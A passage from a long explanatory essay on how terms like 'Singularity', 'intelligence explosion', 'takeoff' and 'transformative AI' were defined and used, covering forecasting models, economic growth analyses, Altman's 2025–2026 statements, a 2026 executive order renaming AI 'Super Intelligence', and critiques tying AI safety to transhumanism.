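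In 2026 the group lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model had ignored the time needed to retrain a system before it benefits from a new algorithm, an obstacle that Eth and Davidson had discussed. One forecaster also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

The same update shows how the group estimates its starting date, the arrival of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The earlier version of the model relied on how long a coding task AI could complete, which made the starting date very uncertain. *A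 simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that changing one of the model's 33 settings could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and offered an alternative model with eight settings.

### What is left of Good and Vinge

Good argued that an intelligence explosion would begin and keep going, but he gave no rate. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that his idea "had more to do with the explosion's beginning" than with what came later. Definitions of takeoff speed add a rate, and they differ in how much they keep of what he and Vinge claimed.

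| Definition | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft takeoff, as Hanson and Yudkowsky debated them | Good's self-improving machine, on Yudkowsky's side, and Vinge's runaway | Any fixed measure of time |
| Bostrom's time bands | Superhuman intelligence as the end point | The cause of the improvement, which appears only in his equation |
| Christiano's doublings | Vinge's expectation of change at unprecedented speed | Self-improvement and superhuman minds |
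| Kokotajlo's five conditions | The fear of losing control, and a world that is hard to recognise | Good's mechanism and any single rate |
| Davidson's 20 to 100 per cent | Vinge's spread of automation to ever more demanding work | Superhuman ability, since the clock stops when AI can do what people do |
| Forethought's years of progress in one year | Good's mechanism, with a condition on returns that he never stated | Effects outside AI research |
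| The AI Futures Project's milestones | Good's mechanism and Vinge's superhuman minds | Effects on the economy and on daily life |

Forethought's measure is the closest to Good's 1962 definition of an explosive development in science, because both concern the pace of research. Christiano's test is the furthest from Good's definition, because cheap robots that never designed anything could meet the test.

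None of the definitions includes the event-horizon thesis. Davidson, Forethought and the AI Futures Project all build models that run up to or past the arrival of superhuman minds. These models require only a few broad quantities to stay predictable, which is compatible with the milder version of Vinge's claim.

Nearly all of these measures also omit Good's condition that the machine be docile. World output, or the share of tasks that AI can do, could double in four years whether or not the machines are obedient. Only Kokotajlo's measure takes into account whether people are in control, because his crucial period ends when they lose control.

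## What does "transformative AI" measure?

"Transformative AI" measures the size of a change in human history, whatever kind of machine causes it. Karnofsky took this approach in May 2016 because he had to decide how to spend money. Open Philanthropy judges a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, and it will fund work that is unlikely to succeed if success would matter enough. Karnofsky therefore asked which developments in history had been the most significant, and whether AI could have a comparable effect. He thought the answer would be no for most causes. He had in mind the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

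### Karnofsky's two definitions

The rough definition, which requires a transition at least comparable to either revolution, leaves so much to judgement that Karnofsky added a detailed one. AI can meet it by fitting any one of three descriptions:

1. **Science:** AI can do all the necessary work of human scientists, without their help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
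2. **Jobs:** AI can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages.
3. **AI-centred technology:** surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs test concerns what AI can do at a given price, so an observer could apply it before the economy changed. It also counts only jobs that existed in 2016, so new kinds of human work would not affect the result. The science test also starts with an ability, but nobody can complete it until people agree on what caused the transition. The test for surveillance and weapons depends entirely on the outcome.

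Karnofsky expected most AI that met the detailed definition to meet the rough one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. If AI could do most jobs but every government banned it from doing them, it would pass the detailed definition's jobs test without meeting the rough definition.

Karnofsky wanted a term less restrictive than "superintelligence", "AGI" or "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person). He included systems that might transform the world by outperforming people in only a few fields, because their benefits and dangers might differ from those of a superintelligence and because his forecast depended on there being many possible paths to transformative AI. A broader term makes a given probability easier to defend, so his forecast is not directly comparable with one for AGI.

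### At least 10 per cent by 2036

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 per cent, and called this estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 1 per cent.

He first looked at surveys of experts. The most useful one, in his view, implied a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 going by the median answer, or by 2034 going by the mean. He gave it little weight because he thought the experts had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with three friends who did AI research, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers worked on a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. The list did not look especially long, many of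 the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The researchers' combined opinions pointed to a chance of 10 per cent or more.

This is weak evidence for an outsider, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The advisers were not a representative sample, and he could not publish most of what they had told him. He did try to show that he was not giving every exciting idea a 10 per cent chance. He gave meat grown from stem cells a chance of 5 per cent or less of competing with ordinary meat within the same twenty years.

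Some people told Karnofsky to discount all such forecasts because AI researchers had raised false alarms before. After Muehlhauser reviewed that history for him, Karnofsky agreed that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, before the mid-1970s, and thought there was a substantial chance he would have believed them. But he found researchers fairly cautious after that, so he discounted their views only somewhat. He also accepted that such an extreme prediction needs strong arguments, but replied that two comparable transitions had already happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300.

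### How large is "comparable"?

In 2019 Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, reported that most people misunderstood the definition. Many had heard that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. In a note for the organization, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. By this standard, AI could change these measures as much as a world war did and still not be transformative.

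The chart is hard to reconcile with one of Karnofsky's examples. He suggested that AI might count as transformative if it sped up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the industrial revolution did. If the Scientific Revolution changed people's lives so much less than the industrial revolution did, an equal speedup in science would count only if it led to something larger.

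In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed three grades instead of a single threshold. "Narrowly transformative" AI brings practically irreversible change to one area of society, such as warfare or education. "Transformative" AI brings such change to most of life and society, and "radically transformative" AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The imaginary machine that doubled the pace of drug discovery would probably be only narrowly transformative. Open Philanthropy uses "transformative" for the highest of these grades, so a forecast of "transformative AI" in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense is a forecast of a smaller change than one in Open Philanthropy's sense.

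*Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 expert survey, used the term for AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This resembles Karnofsky's jobs test, except that his test required only that AI be able to do people's work at a similar cost, not that it actually replace them.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson compared a coming change with the agricultural and industrial revolutions eighteen years before Karnofsky did. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to the Extropian list, he suggested that within about fifty years the world economy's doubling time might fall to between one month and four years. In the same month he published "Is a singularity just around the corner?" In the abstract, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he estimated from historical trends that a switch to fast growth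 was about a century and a half away, though a new technology might bring it sooner.

The doubling times that Bostrom quotes come from a different paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). The version of May 2000 doesn't use the word "singularity" at all. Hanson took 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them derived from estimates of population, and treated history as a few "modes" that each grow at a constant rate. To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, he used the formula

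total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number *a* controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. When *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. When *a* is very large, the economy switches at once to whichever mode is bigger, and as *a* approaches zero, the change becomes extremely gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the transition to farming, which is sharp, and 0.094 for the transition to industry, which is slow.

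| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Bostrom describes the same changes by how long the economy takes to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BC, and it takes ninety minutes today.

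The 6.3-year doubling time is the model's estimate. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to the economy still being in the middle of its slow transition to industry, and Bostrom repeats this qualification. Hanson also tried a simpler model, in which the modes just add up, and it fitted the data almost as well. Its latest mode doubles every 15 years, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, that is hard to interpret. The choice of model greatly affects the forecast. Hanson's preferred model gives the next mode a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, while the simpler one gives a range of about two and a half weeks to four years.

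Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to pre-1900 data. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

He first applied the word "singularity" to these figures in June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and counted both the agricultural and the industrial revolution as examples. He expected machines with human-level intelligence to cause another. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said the article's published opening was too bold, and that in his draft he had written only that such a change "may" come.

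The article gives a speedup of 60 to 250 times, and says that an economy now doubling every 15 years would then double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those speedups gives about three weeks to three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year figure much better, which gives nine days to five and a half weeks.

In this article Hanson was already using "singularity" for almost exactly what Karnofsky later called transformative AI. He measured the change by its economic effect, compared it with the same two revolutions, and said that his forecast did not depend on how quickly machines became more intelligent, because cheap copies of ordinary human-level minds would be enough. Karnofsky later knew Hanson's work. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls the growth-mode paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster mode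 might come. That doesn't show that he took his definition from Hanson, since the two revolutions are an obvious choice for anyone looking for the largest changes in history.

### From 3 per cent to 30 per cent

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her written definition, which Kokotajlo quotes, assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. The software would therefore still count as transformative if a ban delayed the growth.

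*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) restates Cotra's threshold as growth of roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. At a yearly growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 3.8 years at 20 per cent and 2.6 years at 30 per cent.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times |
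| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |
| 32% (Cotra's two and a half years) | 2.5 years | 16 times |

A tenfold rise has some basis in history. In the data Davidson used, world growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. But by Hanson's figures, each revolution made growth more than a hundred times faster, so tenfold is a modest reading of "comparable".

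All the economists in the main survey that Davidson found thought it at least 90 per cent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. Davidson pointed out that the economists had seen figures only for the twentieth century and that nobody had asked them about unlikely extremes.

Davidson explained both the long acceleration of economic growth and its recent steadiness with one feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer societies began to have fewer children. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems. He concluded that growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

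*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the American think tank FAI, objects that results like his depend on "knife edge" assumptions. If machines can do all the work, output depends only on the stock of capital, which now includes digital workers, raised to some power. Diminishing returns eventually slow growth if that power is slightly below 1, but output accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly above 1. Cotra's threshold is therefore a demanding test of economic conditions as well as of AI.

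### Roodman's curve

Karnofsky's comparison assumes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions stand out from the rest of history. David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, tested this against estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). He found that a single accelerating curve fits the estimates very well, and that on this curve the two revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples on a long-term climb". If the curve is extended past 2019, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and becomes infinite in 2047.

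The acceleration comes from technology. Roodman imagined an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology that together produce one unit of output a year. If the first three double over a generation, yearly output doubles, and if technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one, so each rises from 2 to 6. Labour, capital and skills have then tripled, and better technology triples what the economy gets from them, so output grows ninefold, to 36.

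Roodman then added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. The median date for infinite output remained 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. He also fitted the model to the data before a given year and compared its prediction with what happened next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, which suggests that the industrial revolution did break with the earlier trend and can still serve as a landmark. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts, so the date of 2047 looks doubtful.

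In an earlier forecast, from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth peaked in 1968, so the forecast no longer holds. Roodman thought the infinity in his own model showed that the model stops being accurate somewhere before that point, since real inventions take time to spread. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the long-run path of the economy is unstable, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

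Kokotajlo calculated that growth in Roodman's model would reach Cotra's threshold in about 2037, but warned against using it to forecast AI. Faster growth would be an effect of AI, so he compared this to predicting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

### What the term leaves open

Transformative AI doesn't have to improve itself, like Good's machine, or surpass human intelligence, as Vinge's Singularity requires. The rough definition also doesn't set a speed, so a transition that took a century would qualify if it were large enough. Cotra's number sets how fast the economy must grow, but not how quickly it must reach that rate.

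Cotra defended these omissions as the purpose of the term. She told AXRP that Open Philanthropy wanted to identify the effects it cared about while staying "intentionally agnostic about everything else". That let its staff avoid arguments about whether the cause would be one program or many, or whether a machine could love. This is a good defence for a funder, because if many narrow systems together could cause as much upheaval as a superintelligence, a definition that required superintelligence would leave out part of the danger.

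The main drawback is that people may not recognise transformative AI when it arrives. In his note for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser suggested that the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world by 1810, although most of its effects came later. Developments in AI might likewise "lock in" a transformation decades before it is complete. A forecast of transformative AI by 2036 could therefore be correct in that sense even if no one could prove it that year. The jobs test avoids much of this delay, so it is the most useful part of Karnofsky's definition for checking his forecast.

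Cotra also admitted that the term lacks concreteness, and to make a forecast she had to imagine a particular kind of machine. She asked when a developer could afford the computing power to train a single model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere. She based its size on the human brain, which she estimated at about 10^15 operations per second. She assumed the model would need to be about ten times larger, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, gives the results as about an 8 per cent chance before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

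According to the same summary, Cotra would probably have used these comparisons with the brain even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently. If so, the tenfold rise in growth has little influence on her dates, which are estimates of when developers could afford to train a machine with something like the abilities of a remote worker. Although the term "transformative AI" had moved away from Kurzweil's vocabulary, the best-known forecast made with it still built on the forecasts that he and others had based on the brain's computing power. Cotra thought their dates were too early because they underestimated the computation needed to find the right program, so her report included it.

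*Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky's Cold Takes summary of Cotra's report, loosens the definition to AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". It then becomes more specific, concentrating on what he called PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This idea is close to the explosive development in science that Good forecast in 1962.

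### The term in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was explaining the term partly by intelligence. A guide to its staff's writing on AI, on its website that September, describes transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. The same guide lists Karnofsky's 2016 text, whose definition expressly includes systems that lack many human abilities. A surveillance system that changed the world without matching human intelligence would meet his definition but not the newer description. The guide is an introduction for general readers, so the change may be a simplification rather than a deliberate revision. The organisation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and keeps the 2016 definitions online.

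Forecasters who need to track progress month by month have chosen narrower targets, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder and METR's 99 per cent automation of AI research. Both could arrive years before any change in world output, and a company could observe them directly.

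## Were the old words really replaced?

Nobody seems to have published a good yearly count of how often people use "Singularity", "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "transformative AI". Google's Ngram Viewer charts how often a phrase appears in scanned books, but its results for "singularity" include books on black holes and mathematics, and its results for "takeoff" include books on aircraft. "Intelligence explosion" and "transformative AI" have fewer other meanings, but people use them mostly in papers, blogs and forum posts, which the Ngram Viewer doesn't cover.

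A word's count could rise even as the word became less common in writing about AI. If people published ten times as much about AI and mentioned the Singularity twice as many times, the word would be a fifth as common in that writing. A count also can't show which meaning each writer had in mind. The best evidence available is what particular people and organisations called their work. It shows who changed their words, but not how common any of the words were.

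### Who changed and who didn't

The word "singularity" stayed in use after the Singularity Institute gave up its name in 2013, because Singularity University had already agreed to take over the brand. Kurzweil called his 2024 sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and Thorstad was still criticising the "singularity hypothesis" that year. So general readers and some philosophers kept encountering the word, while AI safety researchers and their funders mostly avoided it.

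Those researchers also kept more of the old vocabulary than the newer terms suggest. Yudkowsky in 2013 and Bostrom in 2014 distanced themselves from "Singularity" but still used "intelligence explosion". Others used different terms because they were asking different questions, such as how fast the economy would grow or how large the change would be.

The wording of Tom Davidson's titles changed from "explosive economic growth" in 2021 to "takeoff speeds" in 2023 and "software intelligence explosion" in 2025. He took up Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" when he turned to a question close to Good's.

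### Good's phrase without Good's mechanism

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out a research agenda for Forethought, Davidson's group. It discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately from the intelligence explosion, which makes it easier to doubt one without doubting the others.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends less on self-improvement than their title suggests. Once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, they expect very rapid technological progress, such as a century's worth in a decade. They expect this even if AI doesn't improve its own software, developers soon stop adding computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly than before. This resembles the "explosive development in science" that Good forecast in 1962, and someone who rejects his 1965 argument could still accept MacAskill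 and Moorhouse's forecast.

The paper also departs from Vinge by calling for preparation, since people can prepare only for what they can partly foresee. In their abstract, MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. If the strong event-horizon thesis were true, nobody could usefully draw up such a list. Bostrom made much the same objection to Vinge in 1998.

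### "Recursive self-improvement" in the AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing its own successor, which is the central step in Good's argument. But this definition is broader than Good's, because it could include a system that was good only at AI research, whereas Good's machine had to surpass people at every intellectual activity. The term also doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, since each successor might be a smaller improvement than the last.

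Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could control either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people "in every field". The second is "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense.

Good had mentioned control only in a condition at the end of his argument, but for Wang it was the main issue. Wang also specified "unconstrained" self-improvement, which implied that people could constrain it. Vinge had thought competition would make such constraint impossible.

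### Altman's three dates for the Singularity

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The next sentence says that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". If "event horizon" has Vinge's sense, these statements contradict each other, because the limit on foresight comes with superhuman minds, and by Altman's account nobody had built one yet. He may have meant a point of no return, as the event horizon of a black hole is for anything that falls in. Kahn took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, but that is true only in the loose sense in which Altman called AI tools a "larval" form of self-improvement.

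Altman's "gentle" singularity has neither the sudden runaway nor the unknowability of Vinge's. Altman expected people to get used to each new ability, and found the change so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". His version is closest to the core claim of accelerating change, that technological progress speeds up further progress and people expect too little of it.

This version is also hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is difficult to think of an ordinary year of AI progress that would count against this version.

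Some readers thought Altman had chosen the title to reassure people. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, observes that the title makes the impact of superintelligence sound "big but manageable and even mundane". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that the essay tries to convince people that all will be well when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Neither comment shows that Altman's forecast is wrong. The title can reassure only readers who already expect a singularity to be violent, so it relies on the older meaning that the essay discards.

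In July 2026 Altman said that people were now in the singularity, and reporters explained the word differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which technology can improve itself, which is Good's mechanism. On the same day, Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI surpassing humans, which is Vinge's event. He also wrote that progress becomes impossible to predict in Kurzweil's version, but that is closer to Vinge's view, since Kurzweil thought people could draw useful conclusions about what would follow.

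Altman did not define the singularity in the remarks that ABC News quotes. He called it the moment that he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". Those conversations took place about a decade earlier, around the time Karnofsky was defining transformative AI for Open Philanthropy. People in the industry were evidently still talking informally about the idea of a singularity, whatever they called it. Elon Musk's post, "We are in the Singularity", was a reply to a post about recent advances in AI, and nothing in it indicates which sense he meant.

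By December, Altman was placing the singularity in the future again. Newsweek's Tom Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". If the word meant the same thing each time, this contradicts his earlier statements, which placed humanity past the event horizon in 2025 and in the singularity in July 2026.

Altman's December remarks also brought back the idea that the future is unknowable, which "gentle" had left out. He said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He wanted governments to cap the intelligence of models so that people could still understand the future and "make good predictions" about it. Vinge described the same limit on foresight, but Altman thinks governments could stop the world from reaching it.

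He also wanted limits on "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) because he was not very confident that it would be safe for people. He described it as a button nobody had pushed yet. Unless he had changed his mind since July, he did not mean that Good's process was fully under way, so ABC News's explanation was probably too strong.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and the order doesn't change which technologies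 federal law covers.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. The law defines that as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that only plays chess or recommends films therefore counts as Super Intelligence, although it does not come close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

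A far more capable machine could also meet one definition but not the other. If it surpassed people in every field but chose its own goals, it would meet Bostrom's definition but might not meet the order's, because people would not have set its objectives.

The White House chose the term as praise. According to Giella, it said "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". But Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a level of ability that might be extremely dangerous. Six days before the order, in *'Super Intelligence'*, an article for the news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) described Trump's plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

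This causes problems for anyone who still needs the narrower meaning. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), also published six days before the order, describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban "one type of AI". Someone who read "superintelligence" in the order's sense would think they wanted to ban all AI, including the chess program.

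Other politicians refused to adopt the new usage. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". In his usage, the term would still imply exceptional ability, although it would also include models just short of superintelligence.

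Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) reports that on 2 October the government's AI.gov page used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the page had a new title and did not use "AI" at all. These counts are exact, but they cover a single page and show only how quickly its staff followed an instruction.

Elsewhere, Giella found a mixture of terms. A State Department page called one programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names.

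The White House also applied the new term to the past. Its fact sheet on the order refers to the previous administration's "SI policies", as Inside the Suits notes. Someone who searches government documents for "Super Intelligence" could therefore wrongly conclude that earlier officials made policy about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The legal definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation that defines Super Intelligence. Requiring a high level of ability would bring the official term closer to Bostrom's, while keeping the present scope would put the current broad meaning into law.

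### Replacement, split or cycle?

The newer terms only partly replaced "Singularity". The Singularity Institute changed its name, and Open Philanthropy chose a term that suited its grant-making, but Kurzweil, Singularity University and the press continued to use the old word. From about 2013 to 2024, people writing for AI researchers and funders mostly used the newer terms, while people writing for the general public kept "Singularity".

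This is not a cycle, because the people who gave up the old words have not returned to them with their old meanings. Davidson comes closest, but he returned to "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never dropped. The best-known people who now say "Singularity" are Altman and Musk, who run companies and had no part in the institute's decision to rename itself. They have made the word prominent again without restoring one agreed meaning.

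The split seems to have narrowed since 2025, but nobody can say by how much without a good count. In 2012 Muehlhauser worried that "Singularity" made AI researchers dismiss his institute. By 2026 Altman, the head of a leading AI company, could use the word in public and get serious news coverage, so using it probably hurts a speaker's reputation less than it used to. The word is no less ambiguous than when Bostrom complained about it in 1998, since two news organisations interpreted Altman's remark differently on the same day.

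## Did the new words remove the religious and transhumanist content?

Vinge's 1993 paper discusses immortality, merged selves and benevolent gods, while Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI mentions none of these. Perhaps the argument about machines never depended on them and became clearer without them. Some critics think AI safety writers kept the old hopes and hid them by using more respectable words. Others think part of the content survives as assumptions about where history is going.

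### Does the argument need it?

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion makes no claims about souls, life after death or the fate of the universe. Someone who expects to die at eighty and doesn't want to live longer can accept every step of it. Later writers made it easier to discuss the subject without religious or transhumanist claims. Yudkowsky separated the intelligence explosion from the other meanings of "Singularity", Bostrom dropped the word, and Karnofsky defined AI by its effects and set aside the question of machine consciousness.

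Research on religion gives this view some support. Scholars use the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the belief that people will escape their mortal bodies by moving their minds into machines. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) credits this belief mainly to the roboticist Hans Moravec and to Kurzweil, who popularised Moravec's work. It lists Good's intelligence explosion only among earlier claims and mentions Vinge in a note on side contributions. If this account is right, Good's argument existed before anyone combined it with the religious pattern, so later writers could separate the two again.

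But Good's argument doesn't show why a donor should spend money on AI instead of malaria. Bostrom's answer relies heavily on transhumanist hopes. His "cosmic endowment" is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. In *Superintelligence* he estimated that it could support around 10^35 human lives on planets, or at least 10^58 if people were simulated on computers. Nearly all of the lives in the larger estimate are simulated, so anyone who doubts that software could be a person has to divide it by 10^23.

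In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that colonising the surrounding galaxies one second earlier would create more than 10^29 additional lives. But the resources would last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of losing them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He therefore argued that anyone who wants to maximise well-being should above all reduce "existential risk", the danger that something will wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

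The case for AI safety doesn't have to use these numbers, because a large risk is worth reducing even without the cosmic endowment. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, without counting anyone not yet born. A project that lowers it by only one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a present life on average, but 10^46 of Bostrom's future ones. A tiny risk may therefore be worth reducing only because of the cosmic endowment.

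In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay defending people who worry about AI against their critics, Brennan says that most of them think the risk is large. They generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, and few, if any, have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in these circles discuss arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, but usually treat the results as paradoxes to solve.

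### A Trojan horse for transhumanism?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls it "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her account begins with the Extropians, who in the 1980s and 1990s were openly libertarian and enthusiastic about technology. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' reputation was a problem for transhumanists who wanted academics and governments to take them seriously. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone.

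Transhumanists were also presenting their goals as charity. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that the Singularity was the most effective way it knew to spend a given sum of money for the good of the greatest number of people. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a cure for ageing, argued that this work would save more lives than any other, because more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that rarely kill the young.

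Gleiberman thinks warnings then proved more effective than promises. If AI might cause human extinction, a group that wanted AI could ask for money to develop it safely. Effective altruism supplied a larger audience. Newcomers to the movement are first asked to care about strangers in distant countries, for instance by paying for malaria nets. People who go deeper encounter "longtermism", the view that strangers in the distant future matter just as much and are far more numerous.

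Her best evidence is what people in these circles said they wanted. Bostrom told an interviewer in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping people out, partly because humanity would fail to use its cosmic endowment. Concern for safety alone could not lead to this conclusion, since a world that never built AGI would be safe from it. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) finds the same wish in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which puts a permanent failure to spread beyond Earth in the same category as a nuclear holocaust.

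The grants Gleiberman lists are weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy gave about $8.3 million to a scientist working on ageing and almost $3 million to a laboratory that maps brains, which she describes as the first step towards digital minds. But a funder could support either for ordinary medical reasons. Her explanation is also hard to disprove. She uses "inoculation" to mean admitting a project's dangers to protect it from criticism, so both optimism and alarm about AI count as signs of transhumanism.

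Karnofsky's career does not fit her account well. He came to AI from GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded, and in 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. Someone secretly promoting the institute's goals would be unlikely to do that. He changed his mind over the next few years and publicly explained why.

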